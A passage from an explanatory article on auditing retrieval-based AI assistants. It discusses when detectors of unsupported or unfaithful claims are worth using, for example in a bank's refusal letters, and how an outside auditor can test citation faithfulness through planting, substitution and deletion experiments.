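The right value of c depends on who acts on the flag. For someone reading about a film, a false alarm wastes a minute and a miss does little harm, so c may be close to 1 and the flags would be a nuisance. In a refusal letter, a miss could mean breaking the law and misleading the applicant, while a false alarm means a few reruns. If a miss is more than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm, the bank should check every refusal and doesn't need a detector to select them. Detectors are therefore most useful when c is between these two extremes. The largest saving that Abbas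 and colleagues found was 46%, for Qwen2.5-14B, when they counted a miss as five times as bad as a false alarm and flagged 35% of the claims.

These figures come from models with at most 14 billion parameters and from claims containing numbers. They also depend on how often a model keeps its own value. If a commercial model rarely did, the same detector would have lower precision, and misses would have to do more harm for its flags to be worthwhile.

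### What an outside auditor can test

An outside auditor can't use the best detectors without token probabilities, but she can still do most of the audit if she can supply her own documents. The support check, the run without documents, and the planting and substitution tests require only the text of the answers. Khan and Bhuyan produced 36,690 scored records with free computing, though they used small open models.

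The auditor needs to be more careful with the planting control. The control rate for relevant, uncited passages was zero in Khan and Bhuyan's test, but commercial models often vary between runs and may cite the passage by chance. She should therefore run both the planted and the unedited versions several times and subtract the unedited version's rate from the planted version's.

Counting answers can also reveal the larger effects of deleting a passage. If the deletion lowers the share of runs that give the original answer from 95% to 80%, about 75 runs with the passage and 75 without it would usually be enough to detect the drop.

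To test a product that searches the live web, an auditor would need a version that accepts fixed search results, and a regulator may have to order the developer to provide it.

Abbas and colleagues leave open whether any test without internal access can separate the information a model learned in training from the information it used to answer. The auditor of the bank's assistant can partly avoid this problem by changing the applicant's time in her job to test whether the recommendation depended on it, regardless of whether the model took its rule from the lending policy or learned it in training.
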